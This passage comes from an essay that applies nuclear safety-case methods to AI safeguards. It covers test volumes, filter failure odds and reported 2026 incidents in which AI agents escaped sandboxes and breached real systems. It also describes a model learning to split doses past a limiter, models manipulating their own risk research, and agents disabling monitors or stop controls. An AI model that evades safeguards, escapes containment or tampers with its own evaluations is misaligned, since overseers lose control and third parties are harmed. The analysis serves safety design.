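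Testing also stays manageable if the strongest evidence is required for the limiter, which seldom changes and can stay the same when the model is updated. A Class 3 model needs 44 new tests after each update, or 528 a year if the supplier updates it monthly. If the model had to support a claim of one failure in 10,000, it would need 46,000 tests after each update, or more than half a million a year.

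That saving is limited because an update can also produce a new kind of error. For example, an updated model might start to recommend the wrong drug without exceeding the maximum dose. After each update, the hospital has to check that its list of functions still covers the errors the model can make.

### When someone tries to get round the safeguard

Unlike pipes, people look for gaps in a safety case, and AI models may too. If staff need to give 16 mg and the limiter allows only 10 mg, they could enter two doses of 8 mg. A model whose training rewards it for avoiding blocks might learn to do the same. The limiter would pass every test of single doses and still fail to prevent this, so it also has to track the total dose over several hours.

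Random tests are a poor guide to how well a safeguard will withstand deliberate attempts to get past it. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 1,000. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and a skilled attacker will do better by learning from each refusal.

A developer could write its own version of nuclear security's design basis threat, such as an expert who makes 10,000 attempts over a month, and then hire people to make those attempts. Anthropic has the related goal of making its own testers better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Such testing can show that particular attackers failed, but it doesn't justify claiming a failure rate.

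A capable model can also affect the evidence used to assess it. Anthropic warns that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind their own risk assessments, and that developers should then consider whether the systems have manipulated that research. A nuclear safety case has to allow for a pump failing, but not for a pump altering its own test records. ONR's treatment of insiders is therefore a better starting point here than its reliability table, because it begins with what someone with access could do.

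### Containment and the equipment behind it

AI agents are models that can take actions by themselves. Developers test them in a sandbox, a set of computers meant to be cut off from real systems. Keeping an agent's actions inside the sandbox is a safety function. It would belong in a high category, because without it an agent built to find security flaws could attack real organisations.

In 2026 containment failed at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that its models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal. Anadolu Agency reported that those evaluations were misconfigured. In September another OpenAI model used a mistake in the network settings to reach the internet during training, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI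 safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

A sandbox depends on its network settings much as an emergency pump depends on its electricity supply. Under the support-service rule, the settings take the same class as the sandbox unless containment would hold without them. The company would then have to test them as thoroughly as the sandbox, ask an independent team to look for ways out, and control every later change to the settings.

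The September case fits this explanation best, because the weakness was in a supporting setting. The misconfigured evaluations at Anthropic fit it too. The July case points more towards defence in depth. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI concluded from this case that sandboxing alone can't restrain a highly capable model. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI also acknowledged that its earlier safety assumptions had been too weak. That acknowledgement is consistent with both explanations.

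OpenAI has since disconnected its training environments for advanced models from the live internet and put several barriers around them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents sandboxing as one of four kinds of protection, alongside training models to behave as intended, blocking dangerous actions and monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

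OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying the records of the July incident. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is weak evidence, because the designers already knew what had happened. The September escape was a better test. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports.

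Eighteen minutes would have been soon enough in July, but a faster agent might do its damage within that time. As with an intruder sensor, the class of the monitoring should therefore depend on how quickly an agent could cause harm as well as on how many escapes the monitoring detects.

The support-service rule also applies to monitoring and emergency stops. If an agent could switch off the monitor, or if a stop order relied on the agent's own program to carry it out, the backup could fail together with the sandbox. OpenAI has addressed part of this problem by building its stop control into the infrastructure that runs its models. The control can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on the job to shut itself down.
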